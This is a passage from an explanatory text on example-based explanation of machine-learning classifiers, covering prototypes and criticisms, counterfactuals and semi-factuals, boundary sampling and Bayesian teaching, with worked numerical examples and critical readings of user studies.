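*SPOT* also gives its prototypes weights, and it chooses the prototypes to minimise the total distance those weights must move to match the data. Since the weights aren't fixed in advance, the shortest way to move them matches every case to its nearest prototype, so the total distance is the same as in k-medoids.

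### Counting the steps needed to change a label

Another way to score typicality is to measure how easily small changes to an example alter the classifier's label. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, altered photographs in tiny steps, each changing the pixels to lower the probability the network assigned to the correct label. They used photographs that kept their label after ten steps as prototypes and those that lost it after one as criticisms. These criticisms lie near the decision boundary but may look ordinary to a person.

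To compare methods, they showed paid online workers six categories with six images each and asked which category a new photograph belonged to. The six images were either all prototypes or three prototypes and three criticisms. After discarding answers that took less than 20 seconds or more than three minutes, they had 1,600 answers across seven conditions:

| Selection method | Prototypes only | Prototypes and criticisms |
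|---|---|---|
| Steps needed to change the label | 55.02% | 57.06% |
| MMD-critic | 53.18% | 50.64% |
| Confidence of the network | 52.44% | 49.36% |

Workers who saw six random images from each category scored 49.80%.

Stock and Cisse conclude that their method represents the categories best and that adding criticisms always helps. The order of the scores fits the first claim, but criticisms lowered the score for both MMD-critic and confidence, which contradicts the second. Their method's lead over MMD-critic shrinks from 6.4 points to 3.9 when MMD-critic uses prototypes alone.

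Even the larger gap could be due to chance. The reported spread for each condition, about 3.2 points, matches the standard error expected for a percentage based on about 230 answers (roughly a seventh of 1,600). The standard error of a difference between two conditions is then about 4.6 points. The lead of 6.4 points over MMD-critic is therefore 1.4 standard errors and the lead of 7.3 over random images is 1.6, both too small to pass the usual significance test. As in the pilot, the workers were guessing the true category, not the network's label.

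The method was more persuasive as a way to find out what the network had learned. Stock and Cisse inspected some of the prototypes and criticisms for "basketball". In the training photographs of basketball, 53% included at least one black person and 55% at least one white person. Of the prototypes, 78% included a black person and 44% a white person, compared with about 20% and 90% of the criticisms. This suggested that the network associated black people with basketball. They then collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet that differed mainly in the people's skin colour. The network labelled every photograph of a black person "basketball" and gave the others different labels. A method that represented the training photographs faithfully would have shown the learner roughly equal numbers and hidden the bias.

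The newer user tests are also fairly small. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested automatically chosen prototypes for a program that drives a simulated car. One group of 25 people saw the prototypes and another 25 saw only the unexplained program. People rated the automatic prototypes about as highly as hand-picked ones for acceleration and slightly lower for the other actions. No group saw random cases or criticisms, so the study can't show whether the selection method mattered.

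### What can go wrong

The kernel and the embedding determine which cases count as typical. Widening the kernel for the six photographs to exp(−0.01(x − y)²) changes the photograph with the highest average similarity from the game at 0.5 to the card at 5, the one nearest the mean. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, ResNet-50 placed the most typical picture at 0.50 on average and ViT placed it at 0.38, although both networks had learned from the same photographs. It helps to repeat the selection with a second kernel width or embedding and to be wary of prototypes that appear in only one of the selections.

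Criticisms are often faulty data. A mislabelled or corrupted image resembles few members of its supposed category, so it tends to get a high witness value. Kim and colleagues' criticisms for two breeds of dog included a black-and-white picture and dogs in costumes, which are real variations. For handwritten digits, both MMD-critic and ProtoDash picked out badly written ones. Someone should remove any faulty criticisms before a learner sees them.

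Grouping the cases by the classifier's labels instead of the data set's labels removes part of this problem. If a husky is labelled a wolf in the data set but the classifier labels it a husky, the photograph is grouped with the other huskies and no longer stands out. A photograph that still looks out of place is then more likely to be a mistake by the classifier, which is worth showing.

A more basic problem is that MMD-critic describes the data and not necessarily the model. If it compares raw pixels within the true categories, it will pick the same prototypes for a good classifier, a bad one and one that only detects snow. Using the classifier's labels and measuring similarity inside the classifier both help. Xplique can run MMD-critic on the values in one layer of a network, and *TraNCE* (2025) uses the method to pick image regions that illustrate concepts within a network. For a random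 forest, such as the baseball classifier, similarity can depend on how often the trees sort two cases into the same final group. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) uses such a measure to select prototypes and criticisms. Its criticisms had higher outlier scores than its prototypes and lay farther from the training data, though this mostly confirms that the method selected what it was designed to select.

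Stock and Cisse object that MMD-critic makes only indirect use of how a network tells categories apart, even when it uses the network's embedding of the images. Two photographs can be close together in an embedding and still get different labels. A set of prototypes can therefore be representative of the images the classifier labels "baseball" without showing which features led to that label.

### Whether people understand what a typical example is for

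Learners may not realise why they are looking at a typical case. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people with no technical knowledge of AI about four imaginary tools, for estimating house prices, predicting diabetes, driving a car and identifying birds. The participants looked at cards with mock-ups of twelve kinds of explanation and chose the ones they would find useful.

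Most of them thought the typical examples had been chosen for their similarity to the input. Only a few understood that, as one put it, "you're getting the average", so most missed what they could learn about a model from typical examples. One who saw this said that if the typical diabetes case were a man with details quite different from hers, she would wonder how well the tool worked for people like her.

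Some participants wanted atypical cases. For the self-driving car, one asked about bad weather and driving at night, and another about a dog that suddenly jumps out. Their main concerns were safety and bias, which are hard to judge from a typical drive.

The interviews used invented content and didn't test whether anyone could predict what the tools would do, so they show only how people interpret such examples. But they suggest that each example needs a caption explaining its purpose to the learner, such as "this is what the classifier's 'baseball' pictures usually look like" or "this is an unusual picture that it also calls 'baseball'". One participant saw several typical pictures of the same bird in different colours and guessed that they showed the male and the female, which a caption could have confirmed.

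## Choosing cases that show where the boundary runs

An atypical case, such as one of MMD-critic's criticisms, can lie near the decision boundary or far from it. A classifier with only two inputs, x and y, makes this easy to see. It computes

f(x, y) = 2x + y − 4

and labels a case positive if the result is above zero and negative if it is below. The boundary is therefore the straight line 2x + y = 4, and a case's distance from it is |f(x, y)| / √5. Suppose that x and y both lie between 0 and 4 for nearly all of the data. Four cases then compare as follows:

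| Case | f | Distance from the boundary | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 4 | 1.79 | common |
| (1.5, 1.2) | 0.2 | 0.09 | common |
| (8, −1) | 11 | 4.92 | rare |
| (−2, 8.1) | 0.1 | 0.04 | rare |

The classifier labels all four positive. A search for atypical cases would return (8, −1), the farthest from the boundary, and (−2, 8.1), the closest to it. It would not return (1.5, 1.2), which shows where the label changes among the inputs people actually encounter.

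### Ranking cases by their scores

The easiest way to find boundary cases is to sort the candidate pool by margin, the difference between the classifier's two highest category scores for a case, smallest first. If the classifier turns f into a score for "positive" with the usual logistic formula, s = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), the four cases score 0.982, 0.550, 0.99998 and 0.525. The score for "negative" is 1 − s, so (−2, 8.1) comes first with a margin of 0.05 and (1.5, 1.2) second with 0.10.

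The ranking therefore starts with a case that hardly anyone will encounter. A teacher who wants ordinary boundary cases should first drop the cases with low local density and then rank the rest by margin.

A case's margin also differs from its distance to the boundary. For this classifier, both rank cases in the same order, but a neural network's score can change steeply in one region and slowly in another. Suppose f = 1 for two cases. If f changes by 10 per unit near one and by 0.5 per unit near the other, they are about 0.1 and 2 units from the boundary. Dividing |f| by the local slope gives a rough estimate of the distance. This doesn't work for a random forest such as the baseball classifier, because its score stays flat and then jumps when a tree changes its vote.

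With more than two categories, a case with a small margin may lie near the boundary between two categories or near a point where three or more meet. Scores of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 are an example of the first, and scores of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 are an example of the second, though both have a margin of 0.01. It helps to decide beforehand which two categories the learner should be able to tell apart, and to require high scores for both.

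Ranking a pool by margin always returns some cases, even if none are near the boundary. The smallest margins in a pool of clear photographs may still be large, so someone should check the margins before telling a learner that the cases are close calls.

### Finding the nearest case with a different label

To see that (1.5, 1.2) is close to the boundary, the learner also needs a negative case next to it.

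The usual way to find one is to take a case's nearest unlike neighbour, which is the closest case with a different label. Aryal and Keane (2023) note in *"Even if" Explanations* that early methods for counterfactual explanation often used these neighbours. Suppose the pool also contains two negative cases, (1, 1.1) and (0.5, 2.8). They are 2.19 and 2.62 units from (3, 2), so its nearest unlike neighbour is (1, 1.1). To explain the whole classifier rather than one label, a teacher can find the nearest unlike neighbour of every case in the pool and keep the pairs that are closest together. The cases (1.5, 1.2) and (1, 1.1) are only 0.51 apart, so they would make a good pair.

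In a sparse pool, the nearest unlike neighbour may be far away and differ from the query in almost everything. The alternative is to construct a counterfactual by searching all possible inputs. For a linear classifier, the shortest route to the boundary is perpendicular to it. From (3, 2) it leads to

(3, 2) − (4/5) × (2, 1) = (1.4, 1.2)

and a point just beyond that is the closest counterfactual.

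This counterfactual changes both inputs. Changing x alone would mean lowering it from 3 to just under 1, a change of 2 units instead of 1.79. The result is slightly farther away but easier to understand, because the learner sees that changing x is enough. Changing y alone would require a value below −2, which hardly ever occurs. Counterfactuals for tabular data often involve choosing between the smallest overall change and a change in few features. In Aryal and Keane's example, which changes one feature, a refused loan applicant learns that the lender would have approved a loan with a shorter term.

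### Near misses

If a pair differs in many features, the learner can't tell which difference changed the label. Patrick Winston dealt with this problem in his 1970 doctoral thesis, which described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from structures of toy blocks. The teacher showed the program an arch, made of two upright blocks with a third lying across them, and then near misses, which failed to be arches because of a single important difference. In one near miss the uprights touched, and the program inferred that the uprights of an arch must stand apart.

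A nearest unlike neighbour isn't necessarily a near miss in this sense. The negative case (1, 1.1) and the positive case (1.5, 1.2) differ in both x and y, and a learner might attribute the change in label to either. The teacher can find out which feature changes the label by copying one value at a time from the positive case into the negative one. Raising x to 1.5 gives (1.5, 1.1), which the classifier labels positive. Raising y to 1.2 gives (1, 1.2), which stays negative. The cases (1, 1.1) and (1.5, 1.1) therefore form a near miss that isolates x.

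Copying one value doesn't always change the label. If a classifier responds only to a combination of features, the teacher has to copy two or more values together. Photographs have no separate values to copy, but someone can look for pairs that are alike in most respects. Stock and Cisse, for example, collected photographs that differed mainly in the skin colour of the people in them.

### Cases between the query and the boundary

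Sometimes the learner wants to know why one particular input, the query, received its label. In *Explanation oriented retrieval*, Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) argued that a case between the query and the boundary is more convincing than the most similar case with the same label.

Cummins and Bridge (2006) illustrate the idea in *KLEOR* with a friend who says that you are too drunk to drive. She could point to a person of your weight who drank as much as you and was over the limit. A person of your weight who drank less than you and was still over the limit would be more convincing. Such a case is a semi-factual because it differs from the query in the direction of the boundary but has the same label.

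Doyle and colleagues find these cases with hand-made scoring rules. For each feature and each label, an expert specifies how much a given difference from the query adds to a case's value as an explanation. If the label is "over the limit", a case scores high if the person drank less than the person in the query, and low if they drank more. The method adds up the scores, giving more weight to the more important features, and picks the case with the highest total. According to Cummins and Bridge, an expert who compared the chosen case with the nearest neighbour preferred the chosen one in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query.

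The rules take a lot of work, because a classifier with m features and n categories needs up to m × n of them. Aryal and Keane report that in one user test the researchers had to redefine the rules halfway through. Some features of a chosen case may also weaken the explanation, for example if the person who drank less had also eaten less. In *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, Doyle added automatically generated text that explains why a case is suitable and why it may not be in some respects. A hospital in California used and evaluated his system for decisions about bronchiolitis, a viral infection in young children.

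Cummins and Bridge's method, KLEOR, needs only a measure of similarity. Its simplest version, Sim-Miss, has two steps:

1. Find the query's nearest unlike neighbour.
2. Among the cases with the query's label, pick the one most similar to that neighbour.

For the query (3, 2), the nearest unlike neighbour is (1, 1.1), and the positive case most similar to that neighbour is (1.5, 1.2). The literal definition of a semi-factual requires the positive case farthest from the query, which is (−2, 8.1), 7.89 units away. That case is very close to the boundary, but to a part of it that has little to do with the query.

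Sim-Miss can wrongly pick a case on the far side of the unlike neighbour when a category curves around or has several parts. Global-Sim therefore requires the case to be closer to the query than the unlike neighbour is. Attr-Sim makes the same comparison feature by feature and prefers cases that pass on the most features. All three versions choose (1.5, 1.2) here.

Because Cummins and Bridge used true labels, a nearest unlike neighbour might also be an exception surrounded by cases of the query's own category, with the boundary somewhere else. They dealt with this by restricting where the neighbour could lie. Labelling the pool with the classifier avoids the problem, because any case it labels differently from the query is across the boundary by definition.

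They tested the method on records of 127 drinkers in Dublin pubs, each with five features and the result of a breath test. Thirty staff and students from their department compared pairs of explanations for correct predictions and chose the more convincing one. Sim-Miss beat the hand-made rules by 27 choices to 2, with one tie, and Attr-Sim beat them by 22 to 6. When Sim-Miss was compared with Attr-Sim, each was chosen 14 times. More than half of the participants already knew of the idea, but they chose similarly to the others. Cummins and Bridge concede that the hand-made rules may have been badly chosen for this problem.

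The participants judged only how convincing the cases were and didn't predict any labels. Every prediction they saw was correct, so the result doesn't show whether such cases would also make wrong predictions more convincing. Cummins and Bridge point out that errors in the data tend to collect at the edges of categories, where KLEOR selects its cases, so a selected case may itself be faulty.

Aryal and Keane compared KLEOR with two other ways of choosing semi-factuals, on seven tables of data with between 392 and 39,239 cases. One fits a simple model to the cases around the query and picks the neighbour that this model places closest to the boundary. The other, Most Distant Neighbors, picks a case with the same label that shares many of the query's values but differs from it as much as possible on one feature, wherever the boundary lies. Most Distant Neighbors generally found the semi-factuals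 farthest from the query, while KLEOR's were closer to the nearest unlike neighbour, as its design would suggest. In three of the data sets, every case that Most Distant Neighbors picked differed from the query in more than three features, which makes the comparison hard to follow. The tests involved no learners, and Aryal and Keane call the scarcity of user studies a severe limitation.

Semi-factuals can also mislead learners about what matters. Aryal and Keane describe an experiment by McCloy and Byrne about a man who has an allergic reaction after eating an ice-cream sundae. People saw his choice as more of a cause when they considered that a different choice would have prevented the reaction, and as less of one when they considered that he would have had the reaction even with a banana split. For the linear classifier, (3, 2) would stay positive even if x fell to 1.1. A learner who heard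 only this might conclude that x hardly matters, although the label changes if x falls to 0.9. Showing the semi-factual together with a counterfactual makes this mistake less likely.

### How much of the boundary a pair reveals

Two cases with different labels show that the boundary crosses the line between them. For (1, 1.1) and (1.5, 1.2), the crossing is at about (1.41, 1.18). Anyone who can run the classifier on new inputs can find this point by repeated halving, as with the single threshold. But this gives only one point on the boundary, which could run through it in any direction that separates the two cases.

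A second pair, (0.5, 2.8) and (0.5, 3.2), shows that the boundary also passes close to (0.5, 3). If the learner knows that the boundary is straight, the two pairs are enough to locate it approximately.

In d dimensions, a linear boundary has the equation

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d = b

which contains d + 1 numbers. Multiplying all of them by the same amount doesn't change the boundary, so only d are free, and it takes d points to determine them. The points must also be in general position, meaning that none of them is redundant. In three dimensions, for example, three points on one line are not enough, because a plane can still rotate around that line. A linear boundary in the baseball classifier's 4,096-number embedding would take 4,096 points. Nobody will study that many pairs, so a teacher has to concentrate on a few features or rely on what the learner already knows.

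The pairs should also be far apart from one another, because a learner gets little more from two nearly identical pairs than from one. Suppose each pair locates a point on the boundary to within 0.05 units on either side. If the two points are 3 units apart, the learner's estimate of the boundary's direction can be off by about 2 degrees, compared with about 18 degrees if they are 0.3 units apart.

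All this assumes that the boundary is straight. If it is curved, even d points show only where it runs near each of them. Poché and colleagues also warn that the line between two cases may cross the boundary several times. The two cases get different labels whether the line crosses once or three times, so anyone presenting the pair as a simple change from one category to the other should first test a few points in between.

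### When the nearest boundary point looks identical

For an image network, the closest counterfactual can look exactly like the original. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that each runs from 0 to 1 and that the nearest point on the boundary is 1 unit away. The network's label would change if every number shifted by

1/√150,528 ≈ 0.0026

in the right direction. This is about two-thirds of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image, so nobody would see it. By comparison, two photographs whose numbers differ by 0.3 on average are at least 116 units apart.

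The boundary can be this close because many tiny changes add up. Suppose the network's score is roughly linear around the image, with a slope of wᵢ for the i-th number. Shifting every number by ε in the direction that lowers the score then reduces it by about ε × Σ|wᵢ|. The sum has 150,528 terms, so the total reduction can be large even though each shift has little effect.

Researchers call such images adversarial examples and mostly use them to test how easily a network can be fooled. They meet the definition of a counterfactual, as Poché and colleagues acknowledge, and they show that the boundary is nearby. But the learner sees two pictures that look identical and have different labels, and can't tell what label to expect for the next one.

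Restricting the search to real images solves this problem. A nearest unlike neighbour from the pool is plausible by definition, and it usually differs from the query in ways that a person can see. However, the difference is larger, often in several respects at once.

A program that generates realistic images can create examples that fall between real ones. Aryal and Keane describe PIECE, a 2021 method that finds features of the query that are unusual for the other category. It replaces them one at a time with features that are normal for that category, and the last image before the label changes serves as the semi-factual. Poché and colleagues are wary of this approach because it uses one model to explain another, and they wrote in 2023 that even the most recent generators did not consistently produce plausible images.

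The smallest visible change may not be the most useful either. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, a 2026 study of counterfactuals, cites earlier work in which people made their own counterfactuals for images. They made broader changes, and the results looked more like typical members of the other category.

### Sampling realistic inputs at a chosen confidence

Booth and colleagues found ambiguous images with Bayes-TrEx, a method that searches for realistic inputs on which a classifier's confidence is close to a chosen level. Their example is a classifier that tells corgis from loaves of bread. One can easily alter an arbitrary image until this classifier gives each label 50%, but such an image would almost never occur in practice and reveals little about how the classifier usually behaves.

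Bayes-TrEx therefore gives every possible input a weight that combines the two requirements. For an input that should be ambiguous between two categories, the weight is proportional to

p(x) × exp(−a² / 2σ²) × exp(−(b − 0.5)² / 2σ²)

Here p(x) is how likely the input is to occur, a is the difference between the scores of the two categories, and b is the lower of those two scores minus the highest score of any other category. b equals 0.5 only if the two categories split all the confidence equally, so this term rules out inputs that the classifier also confuses with a third category. The tolerance σ is needed because inputs with scores of exactly 0.5 are too rare for a random search to find. Booth and colleagues set it to 0.05. Scores of 0.55 and 0.45 then reduce the weight to 8% of its maximum, and scores of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.005%.

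The weights lead to the opposite choice from ranking by margin. If inputs like (1.5, 1.2) were a thousand times as common as inputs like (−2, 8.1), Bayes-TrEx would draw (1.5, 1.2) about 150 times as often as (−2, 8.1), even though the latter is closer to the boundary.

For images, the method works as follows:

1. Train a generator that turns a short list of random numbers into a realistic image.
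2. Start from one such list and repeatedly propose changes to it.
3. Generate the image for each proposal, run the classifier on it and calculate the weight.
4. Accept or reject each proposal in such a way that the search visits images in proportion to their weights.

Booth and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each target. Each sample took 1.18 seconds for handwritten digits, so one pair of digits took about 40 minutes.

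The search found ambiguous images for 38 of the 45 pairs of digits, while the test set contained them for 10. For pictures of clothes, the numbers were 28 and 12. The search failed for some pairs of digits that look very different, such as 0 and 7. A failure might mean that no realistic image lies on that part of the boundary, or that the search missed one.

The search rarely succeeded with sharp images, so these examples came from a generator that produces less realistic ones. As a result, the learner sees the boundary in somewhat unnatural pictures.

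The method can also produce a series of images that runs from one category to the other. Booth and colleagues generated images at eleven levels of classifier confidence, from a certain 8 to a certain 9, and the lower loop of the 8 gradually shrank to a stroke. Between T-shirts and trousers, two separate legs appeared even in images that the classifier scored as 90% T-shirt. Unlike a single ambiguous image, a series like this can suggest which features matter. Booth and colleagues didn't test whether people learned anything from the images.

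### Showing a range or several pairs

A counterfactual can cover a range of values instead of a single point. For the linear classifier, the statement "any x from 0.5 to 0.9 with any y from 1.5 to 2 is negative" describes a box on the negative side of the boundary. To verify it, we only need to check the corner closest to the boundary, (0.9, 2), where f is −0.2.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared such intervals with single counterfactuals. They showed 236 online participants houses described by ten features, along with a random forest's estimate of each price. One group saw no explanation, one saw how much each feature had contributed to the estimate, one saw a single counterfactual and one saw intervals. The counterfactuals showed which changes would lower the predicted price by 50,000. This threshold took the place of a decision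 boundary because the model predicted a number rather than a category.

In the first twenty trials, participants saw the model's prediction and estimated the true price. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations (p < 0.05). The p-values were 0.079 for single counterfactuals and 0.163 for feature contributions. In a later block, participants chose whether to rely on the model or on their own estimate. The interval group relied on the model more often than the control group, but only when all ten features were visible.

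Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are superior, but the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant. Intervals beat the control group and single counterfactuals narrowly failed to, which is weak evidence that intervals are the better of the two. In the second block, the test closest to fidelity, participants had to predict the model's estimate for twenty new houses, and no group did significantly better than any other. The intervals seem to have helped people use a prediction they could see, but not predict what the model would do.

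Several pairs can also show more of the boundary. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, studied boundaries in ordinary software, where a small change to the input changes the program's behaviour. In one pair, an email address with a single dot between two letters is valid, but the same address with two dots there is invalid. A language model wrote a short explanation for each of twenty pairs, and 27 software professionals rated the explanations. About 64% of the ratings were positive and 17% negative.

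In interviews, six of the participants wanted more pairs, and varied ones, around each boundary so that they could see how the behaviour changes. One survey respondent argued that a boundary is really a set of values. Others complained about pairs in which both outputs belonged to the same kind of behaviour and so showed no boundary. The study recorded these preferences but didn't test whether more pairs improved anyone's predictions. It also covered programs with explicit rules, which are usually easier to state than the boundary of an image classifier.

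For three of the four programs, Akbarova and colleagues chose the pairs by a method that would also work for a classifier. They started with the 100 pairs that had the largest change in output for the smallest change in input. They picked ten of these by repeatedly adding the pair that differed most from those already chosen, then kept five that covered different kinds of behaviour and were short enough to read easily. For a classifier, the starting list could be the closest pairs of unlike neighbours, and the final selection could cover each pair of categories that the learner needs to tell apart.

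## Bayesian teaching: choosing the set from which a modelled learner would infer the right answer

Bayesian teaching uses an explicit model of the learner to calculate what a person would conclude from the cases, which none of the methods described so far does. It favours the teaching sets that would lead the modelled learner to the right belief.

### The rule and its four parts

Yang and Shafto (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, proposed the following rule for explaining machine learning models:

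P_T(x|Θ) ∝ P_L(Θ|x) P(x)

Here Θ is the target, or what the learner should come to know, and x is a set of cases. P_L(Θ|x) is the probability that the learner model assigns to the target after seeing the set. P(x) expresses any preference the teacher has among sets, such as for smaller ones. Multiplying the two gives the set's score, and dividing that by the sum of the scores for all sets gives P_T(x|Θ), the probability that the teacher shows this set.

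Applying the rule requires choosing the target, the candidate sets, the learner model and the way to select a set. The candidate sets might be every set of three photographs that the classifier labels "baseball". If the teacher has no preference among these sets, P(x) drops out of the calculation.

The learner model consists of a prior, which is what the learner believes before seeing any cases, and Bayes' rule for updating it. The learner's belief in a hypothesis grows if the cases are more probable under it than under its rivals.

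Finally, the teacher uses the scores to choose a set, either by always showing the one with the highest score or by drawing one at random with probabilities P_T. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses a version of the rule that covers both, raising P_L(Θ|x) to a power α. At α = 0 the teacher is equally likely to pick any set, at α = 1 the teacher picks each set with probability proportional to its score, and at very high values the teacher nearly always picks the set with the highest score.

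Yang, Folke and Shafto point out that MMD-critic also fits this scheme, with the kernel in place of the learner model. MMD-critic in effect assumes that people judge similarity as the kernel does.

A set of examples can be typical of a category and still teach it badly. Ho and colleagues give the example of teaching "even numbers" with three numbers. Random draws from the even numbers are equally likely to produce 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202, but someone who saw 2, 2, 2 would probably conclude that the category contains only the number 2. A typical set has a high P(x|Θ), the probability of the examples given the category, whereas a good teaching set has a high P_L(Θ|x), the probability the learner assigns to the category given the examples. A good teaching set must therefore also be evidence against the other conclusions the learner might draw.

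### A worked example

Suppose a classifier describes each case by a single number and has learned that the mean of a category is 2.4. The teacher wants to convey this mean with two cases chosen from 1, 2, 3 and 5. The learner's prior for the mean is N(0, 4), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 4. The learner also knows that cases scatter around the category's mean with variance 1.

After n cases with average x̄, the learner's belief about the mean is another bell curve, with

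variance = 1/(1/4 + n)

estimate = n × x̄ × variance

For two cases, the variance is 4/9 and the estimate is 8/9 of their average. P_L(Θ|x) is the height of this curve at 2.4, which is proportional to

exp(−(2.4 − estimate)² / (2 × 4/9))

Dividing each pair's value by the sum over all six pairs gives the probability that the teacher picks it:

| Pair | Average | Learner's estimate | Probability that the teacher picks it | Likelihood as a random draw, relative to (2, 3) |
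|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 2.5 | 2.22 | **0.27** | 1 |
| (1, 5) | 3 | 2.67 | **0.26** | 0.02 |
| (1, 3) | 2 | 1.78 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| (2, 5) | 3.5 | 3.11 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| (1, 2) | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| (3, 5) | 4 | 3.56 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The pair (1, 5) is the least typical of the six, but it teaches the mean almost as well as (2, 3) because its two cases lie on opposite sides of the mean. The prior also pulls the learner's estimate towards 0, so the ideal pair would average 2.7. For the same reason, Zhu's teacher showed tumours averaging 13 mm to convey a mean of 10 mm.

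This result depends on the learner being certain of the category's variance. Suppose the learner thinks the variance is equally likely to be 1 or 4. They give the correct value, 1, a probability of 62% after seeing (2, 3) but only 8% after seeing (1, 5), because cases so far apart suggest a broad category. If the target includes the variance as well as the mean, (2, 3) scores nearly eight times as high as (1, 5). A balanced pair of atypical cases is therefore a good choice only if the learner already knows how varied the category is, or if the category really is varied.

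Some evidence suggests that good teaching sets need not be typical. Yang and Shafto describe an earlier experiment in which a program sorted images into categories and chose a few to represent each. People who saw images chosen by Bayesian teaching inferred the program's categories more accurately than people who saw the most typical ones, though Yang and Shafto give no figures. They also cite a study that chose vowel sounds to teach a simulated infant. The chosen sounds resembled adults' speech to infants, in which some vowels vary more than in ordinary speech.

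### When learners know that a teacher chose the cases

The rule comes from a psychological theory of teaching. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) modelled a learner who takes into account that a teacher chose the cases.

Suppose the classifier's "baseball" category might contain only photographs of games, or photographs of games and of baseball cards in equal numbers. A learner who considers both equally likely sees one photograph of a game from the category. If it was drawn at random, it was certain to show a game if the category contains only games, and had a 50% chance of showing one if the category also contains cards. The learner should therefore give "only games" a probability of 2/3.

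The learner can infer more if a teacher chose the photograph. A teacher who wants to convey "games and cards" can settle the question by showing a card, whereas showing a game leaves the learner with a probability of only 1/3 for the right answer. With α = 1, this teacher shows a game with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 1/4. A learner who reasons this way raises the probability of "only games" to 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.80. A teacher who anticipates this will show a game even less often, which raises the probability to 0.86, and further rounds bring it toward 1. The learner ends up treating the absence of a card as strong evidence that the category has none.

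Shafto and colleagues repeat these steps until the answers stop changing. Yang and Shafto describe their rule as a one-step approximation. Under this rule, the teacher reasons about the learner, but the learner treats the cases as an ordinary sample.

To test the theory, Shafto and colleagues had 73 students play a "rectangle game". The teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points to help someone else work out where it is. The computer labels each point as inside or outside. Eighteen of the students played the teacher, and the main analysis covers the rounds in which they marked two points. After adjusting for area, 87% of their inside points were in the rectangle's corners and 97% of their outside points were close to its edge. Points in the corners show how far the rectangle extends, and outside points near the edge rule out larger rectangles.

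The students then guessed rectangles from labelled points. Those who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with the points near the corners. A group of 29 students who picked the points themselves did not tend to do this. This suggests that people infer more from cases they believe someone chose to teach them, but the two groups also saw different points. When one point was inside and one outside, the theory predicted that students would place the inside point in a corner, but only those who had already played the teacher tended to do so.

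A second experiment separated the effect of the examples people saw from the effect of what they believed about how those examples were chosen. It used 27 cards, each showing a line, most of them of medium length. When 28 students each picked three cards to teach someone the range of lengths, nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long line. Another 84 people saw three cards, either chosen by one of these students or drawn at random. Half were told that a teacher had chosen the cards and half that they were random, whichever was true. They rated how likely new lines were to belong to the category. Those who believed a teacher had chosen the cards accepted a narrower range of lengths (p < 0.005). The range was narrowest among people who saw random cards but believed a teacher had chosen them.

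Learners should therefore know how the cases were chosen. If someone presents ten randomly chosen baseball photographs as a teaching set, a learner may infer from the absence of baseball cards that the classifier doesn't count them as baseball.

### Teaching a classifier of children's faces

Vong, Sojitra and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian teaching of image categories*, tested whether the rule helps people predict a classifier. They trained the classifier on 484 photographs of children showing six emotions, such as anger and surprise. It represents each emotion by a mean, and these means were the target. They used the learner model from the worked example, extended to describe each photograph with many numbers instead of one.

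In each trial, participants saw a new face and three example faces from each of two categories, called only A and B. They had to say which category "the robot" would choose, and never learned whether they were right. One group saw the sets with the highest teaching probabilities, another saw random sets, and a third saw the sets with the lowest. The 105 participants scored as follows:

| Example sets | Participants | Fidelity |
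|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 36 | 72.5% |
| Random | 36 | 69.3% |
| Unhelpful | 33 | 66.6% |

The scores come in the predicted order, and a test for a trend across the three groups was significant (F(1, 102) = 6.29, p = 0.013), but this test doesn't show that helpful sets beat random ones. The reported F value implies a standard error of about 2.3 points for the difference between two groups. Helpful sets scored 3.2 points higher than random sets, a difference of 1.4 standard errors, which is too small to be significant by itself.

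The experiment also contained few classifier errors. Vong and colleagues left out 32 of the 120 trials because the classifier's label matched neither option, and in 78 of the remaining 88 the classifier had named the true emotion. A person who recognised every emotion and ignored the classifier would have scored 89%, well above any of the groups, although the participants had to work out from the examples which emotions A and B stood for.

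Vong and colleagues call the effect relatively small and suggest two reasons. People already know a lot about facial expressions, so three examples may not change their minds. The method also chose examples for each emotion separately, regardless of the face in question or the other category on the screen. Many of the supposedly unhelpful sets led both the simulated learner and the participants to the right answer. When the simulation took each whole trial into account, the simulated learner's confidence in the right answer correlated moderately with the share of people who chose it (r = 0.49). This correlation suggested choosing examples to suit each trial.

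### Choosing examples for each photograph

Yang, Vong and colleagues did this in the larger study from which the barn labelled "flagpole" comes. The target was now the classifier's label for one photograph. A teaching set had four photographs, two from the category that the classifier had named and two from an alternative. They calculated the learner's probability of predicting the right label as

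P_L = f(named) / (f(named) + f(alternative))

where f(named) measures how well the new photograph fits with the two examples from the category that the classifier named, and f(alternative) does the same for the other two. For the barn, a helpful set would contain flagpole photographs that resemble it and barn photographs that don't, as measured in the classifier's embedding.

The study had 631 participants in 15 groups. Each participant did 150 trials of the same kind of task as with the faces. The classifier was right in 50 trials and wrong in 100, and when it was wrong, the two options were its label and the true one. The groups differed in whether they saw examples, whether these were "helpful" or "random", and whether the categories had their real names or were called A and B. Some groups also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influence the classifier's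 output.

The main comparison was between 76 people who saw only the photograph with the category names and 66 who also saw helpful examples and saliency maps:

| Trials | No explanation | Helpful examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

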